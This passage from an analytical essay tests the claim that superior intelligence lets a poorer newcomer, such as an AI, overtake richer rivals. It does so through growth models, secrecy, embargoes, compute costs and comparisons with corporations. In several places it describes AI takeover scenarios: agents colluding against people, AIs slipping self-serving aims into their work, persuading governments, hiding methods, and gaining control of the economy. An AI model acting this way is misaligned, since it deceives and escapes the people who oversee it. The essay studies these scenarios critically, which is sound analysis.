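Suppose a newcomer with 1 unit of resources competes with a rival that has 1,000. The newcomer's holdings after $t$ years are $e^{at}$ and the rival's are $1{,}000\,e^{bt}$. They are equal when

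$$t=\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{a-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two growth rates, and $\ln 1{,}000$, the natural logarithm of 1,000, is about 6.9. If the newcomer grows at 50% a year and the rival at 5%, the newcomer catches up after 6.9 ÷ 0.45, or about 15 years. The table keeps the rival's growth at 5% and also covers other growth rates for the newcomer and a much larger starting gap.

| Newcomer's growth rate | Starts 1,000 times behind | Starts 1,000,000 times behind |
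|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 years | 276 years |
| 50% | 15 years | 31 years |
| 500% | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

These rates compound continuously, so 50% means growing by 65% over a year and 500% means growing about 148-fold.

The table supports the advocates' case by showing that differences in growth matter far more than differences in starting wealth. Making the handicap a thousand times worse only doubles the time needed to catch up. Any lasting advantage in growth eventually overcomes the handicap, though an advantage of one percentage point takes almost 700 years.

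But the model assumes that the newcomer keeps growing fast, which is hardest to believe near the end. A small firm can grow very fast by taking customers and workers from others, but this gets harder as it approaches its rival's size. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes that growth of 30% a year is unprecedented for a whole economy, and describes explosive growth by 2100 as plausible but far from certain.

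The model also assumes that intelligence is what makes $a$ larger than $b$. That claim has content only if "intelligence" doesn't simply mean success. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, the writer recalls the question of whether Donald Trump is the most intelligent person in the world if intelligence means achieving goals.

Growth might also speed up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an article by a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers this possibility. If machines could do all the work, a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. The article uses the formula

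$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ measures how strongly size raises growth. Suppose $k$ is 0.01, and two countries start with 8 units and 1 unit. At first they grow at 8% and 1% a year. After 12 years the larger has 200 units and the smaller has about 1.14, so the ratio has risen from 8 to about 176. (Six months later the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so nobody should take it literally for long.)

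This kind of growth favours whoever starts ahead. A newcomer that starts 1,000 times smaller falls further behind unless its $k$ is more than 1,000 times its rival's. Forethought adds that countries that trade with one another behave like one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined.

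### What the rival can do

So far, the rival has grown at its usual rate and ignored the newcomer, but a real rival could buy the same kind of intelligence. If it puts 10 of its 1,000 units into an AI system as good as the newcomer's, those 10 units also grow at 50% a year and stay ten times as large as the newcomer's holdings. A lead in intelligence therefore beats larger holdings only if the rival can't buy equally good intelligence, at least for a while.

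Grace also argues that AI tools can narrow a machine's lead over people. A machine that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who had AI tools too. One reader replied that two AIs working together would beat a person paired with an AI, since the person would slow things down. Grace thinks the delay matters mostly for quick, frequent tasks. For example, being able to multiply in your head may save you money on groceries, but it helps less with a large financial decision, when you have time to find a calculator.

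Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that there could be billions of highly capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, so its rivals may have many machines on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents loyal, and the agents might cooperate with one another against us. Kraus replies that the agents might not need to be perfectly loyal to prevent widespread collusion. Who is right depends on how well people can control AI systems, and a larger lead in intelligence doesn't settle that question.

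The rival could also copy the newcomer's methods. Both would then grow at the same rate and the gap would stop closing, so the newcomer has to keep its methods secret until it catches up. If the rival copies them after four years, a newcomer growing at 50% will have reduced a 1,000-fold gap only to about 165-fold. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

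Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project can gain from secrecy without being very inventive. In his model, each project can use every published discovery plus its own secret ones. Suppose a leading company makes 11 discoveries a year and publishes none, while nine competitors each make 10 and publish half. The leader can use the 45 published discoveries and its own 11, or 56 a year, while each competitor can use only 50. The leader's advantage grows every year, although it makes only 11 of the 101 discoveries.

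The competitors could respond by sharing everything they discover with one another and nothing with the leader, which would give them 90 discoveries a year against the leader's 11. Kokotajlo thinks such an alliance would be hard to organise, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also says that a successful alliance would be another project with a lead. That supports his claim that somebody could get ahead, but here the side with more researchers would be ahead.

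Secrets are hard to keep, too. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and businessmen smuggled the designs out. More recently, according to Forethought, OpenAI published a graph that made similar systems much easier to build when it announced o1, a model that spends longer thinking before it answers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to become rarer once AI does the research, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter thinks that even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a strict trade embargo.

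An embargo would do much more harm to a small newcomer than to a large rival. Suppose it cut the newcomer's growth from 50% to 10% and the rival's from 5% to 4%. The newcomer would need about 115 years to catch up instead of 15. Even large countries depend on others for essential goods. For example, no country can make advanced computer chips entirely by itself.

The rival might take what the newcomer has. Suppose it starts paying attention once the newcomer is one hundredth of its size, and has a 10% chance of seizing everything each year after that. A newcomer growing at 50% needs another ten years to catch up, and has about one chance in three of surviving them. At 500% it needs only eleven months, and survives about nine times in ten. Fast growth is valuable partly because it leaves others less time to respond.

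### Money buys intelligence too

For most of history, money could buy the work of clever people but could not make anyone cleverer. Money can now buy the chips and electricity that produce machine intelligence, and the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, mostly on data centres. If intelligence is the master resource because it can be used to obtain capital and energy, then by the same reasoning capital and energy could also be called master resources, because they can be used to obtain intelligence.

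The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that with advanced AI, money will buy real-world results much more effectively, while people without money will find it harder to gain power. Talented people would have less chance of rising far above their starting point, so a great increase in intelligence would make existing wealth matter more. Advocates of the master-resource argument can object that this prediction assumes the machines keep working for whoever pays them.

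Supporters of the argument mainly reply that intelligence can reduce the computing power it needs. Better algorithms let the same chips do more, and people or machines can discover them without buying another chip. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the slowest rate in that range would cut the requirement about 20-fold, and the fastest about 4,000-fold. In 2025 Epoch found that the price of using a model at a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, although cheaper chips and competition between companies also contribute.

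If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, better algorithms alone could make up for having 1,000 times fewer chips in about six and a half years, or in 4 to 12 years across Epoch's range. But the rival's algorithms would have to not improve during that time, and the newcomer would have to match the progress of the whole field by itself. Discoveries that everyone shares don't close the gap, because each halving lets a company with 1,000 chips do the work of 2,000 and a company with one chip do the work of two.

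Energy and capital, like intelligence, can be used to produce more of themselves. A solar panel in a sunny place usually generates as much energy as it took to make within a year or two, and it keeps working for decades. So advocates have to show that intelligence multiplies faster than other resources do, or that owners of those resources can't share in the gains.

Competition for chips provides a better argument for a lead in intelligence. Forethought suggests that a leading AI company could buy up most of the world's AI chips, because its superior algorithms would make each one more productive. If a chip earned $10,000 a year with ordinary software and $28,000 with the leader's, the leader could outbid everyone else, even if it had started with less money. This only works while the software remains secret and somebody is willing to lend the leader the money to bid.

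### Who keeps what an AI earns

The catch-up model gives the newcomer 1 unit and lets it keep everything it earns. But AI systems hold no property and their owners take the revenue, so an AI starts with nothing, and its holdings would stay at zero whatever its growth rate. Even an AI with some money of its own would never catch up if it earned 50% a year but gave nine tenths of that to its owner, because its holdings would then grow at 5%, the same rate as its rival's.

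Grace mentions that an AI could gain influence without being paid if it wrote advertisements that did their job but also slightly furthered its own aims. She also imagines AI systems that can't own property or vote but are very persuasive. They might claim to be an oppressed minority, and there would be a constant risk that people would willingly give them power.

An AI could also control things it doesn't own, just as chief executives direct factories that belong to shareholders and fund managers invest other people's savings. Scott Alexander makes this case in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He finds their story, in which an AI takes over through hacking and an engineered disease, needlessly dramatic. In the scenario he prefers, companies gradually hand an AI control of the economy because that makes economic sense, and investors compete to build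 automated factories for it to run.

This is a strong answer to the claim that an AI is harmless because it can't have a bank account, but it gives little support to Priority. An AI that gains control this way doesn't overcome the people who hold the resources, because they put it in charge. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and a court can enforce the decision if necessary. Owners might find it much harder to dismiss an AI if they could no longer run their factories without it.

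### Corporations

Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, argued that people already share the world with corporations, which are artificial creatures that act as intelligent agents. Corporations can do things that no individual can, and many are also rich. If greater ability, or greater ability combined with greater wealth, always led to control, corporations should be ruling people by now.

Grace tests the argument about AI danger by replacing machines with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match human ones and are far more capable than any one person, so by the same reasoning they should eventually take control of the future from us. She thinks this version identifies real problems, but that people generally don't consider them deadly to the species. Anyone who accepts the original argument therefore has to explain what makes machines different. *Why not just think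 of AGI like a corporation*, a transcript of a video by Robert Miles, describes some people who conclude from the comparison that corporations need much tighter control and others who conclude that AI will be manageable, as corporations are.

The English East India Company was a corporation that came to rule millions of people. By the early nineteenth century, it had an army of more than 200,000 men and governed much of India. The British government took over in 1858. The Company relied on its soldiers, loans from Indian bankers and alliances with Indian rulers, and it took power where no government was strong enough to stop it. Its history isn't evidence that it was more intelligent than the people it ruled.

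Defenders answer that corporations lack the kind of intelligence they have in mind. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, as opposed to thinking faster or better. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from an online reference work on AI safety, argues that a company can divide the design of an airliner among thousands of engineers and produce something no single engineer could, but that if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it would have done best to pick its strongest player and would not have played much better than that person. Hiring more people doesn't make anybody think faster, and a company can't redesign its employees' brains.

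Companies also do a poor job of pursuing their goals. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* argues that if they were perfectly efficient, we could get the best nuclear power plant people can imagine by paying a company to build it under the right contract. Employees also have their own interests. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the managers who risked prison would not receive most of the benefit. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog post on AI risk, considers Google without such limits. If everyone there could share thoughts directly, remember as much as they liked and think 100 times faster, its author believes the company could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

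These are good reasons not to treat corporations as a test of superintelligence, but they aren't evidence for Priority. One difference Arbital lists is that strongly superhuman thinking might let a machine rapidly overcome its material disadvantages, which is the claim the comparison was supposed to test. Arbital also says that governments, trading partners and other corporations of similar size keep each corporation in check. Other AI systems of similar ability could do the same to a machine, unless one of them got far ahead before the others could respond.

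### When a lead is enough

For Priority to hold, the newcomer needs an advantage that its rival can't buy or copy in time, and it has to keep and protect its earnings until it has caught up. A company with the only copy of the best AI is the most promising candidate. Forethought examines this case under deliberately generous assumptions. The company acquires $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought itself estimates that capital would take about a year to double soon after human-level AI arrives. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion.

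Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, because AI might improve a lot before it has to build anything. Forethought still considers the scenario unlikely, though surprisingly plausible. Governments would have strong security reasons to step in, and the company would need to resist them in court and through lobbying while its rivals tried to catch up. The scenario depends heavily on both intelligence and the $1 trillion the company starts with.

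Advocates can reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would meet the conditions itself by keeping its secrets, finding a way to hold money and persuading governments to leave it alone. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares comparing the contest to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". The modern army would certainly win because of its better weapons, though its soldiers are no more intelligent than the cavalrymen. A machine would first have to build a similar lead in technology, and it would be vulnerable until then.

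How much an AI could achieve through intelligence depends on its surroundings. Nintil gives the example of a small data centre sent back in time to the middle of the Amazon jungle, where its intelligence would achieve nothing of interest. It could achieve somewhat more in seventeenth-century London, but still very little. An AI would be more dangerous in a society where strangers can rent computing power almost anonymously and people do much of their business through screens, so that a machine can pass for a person.
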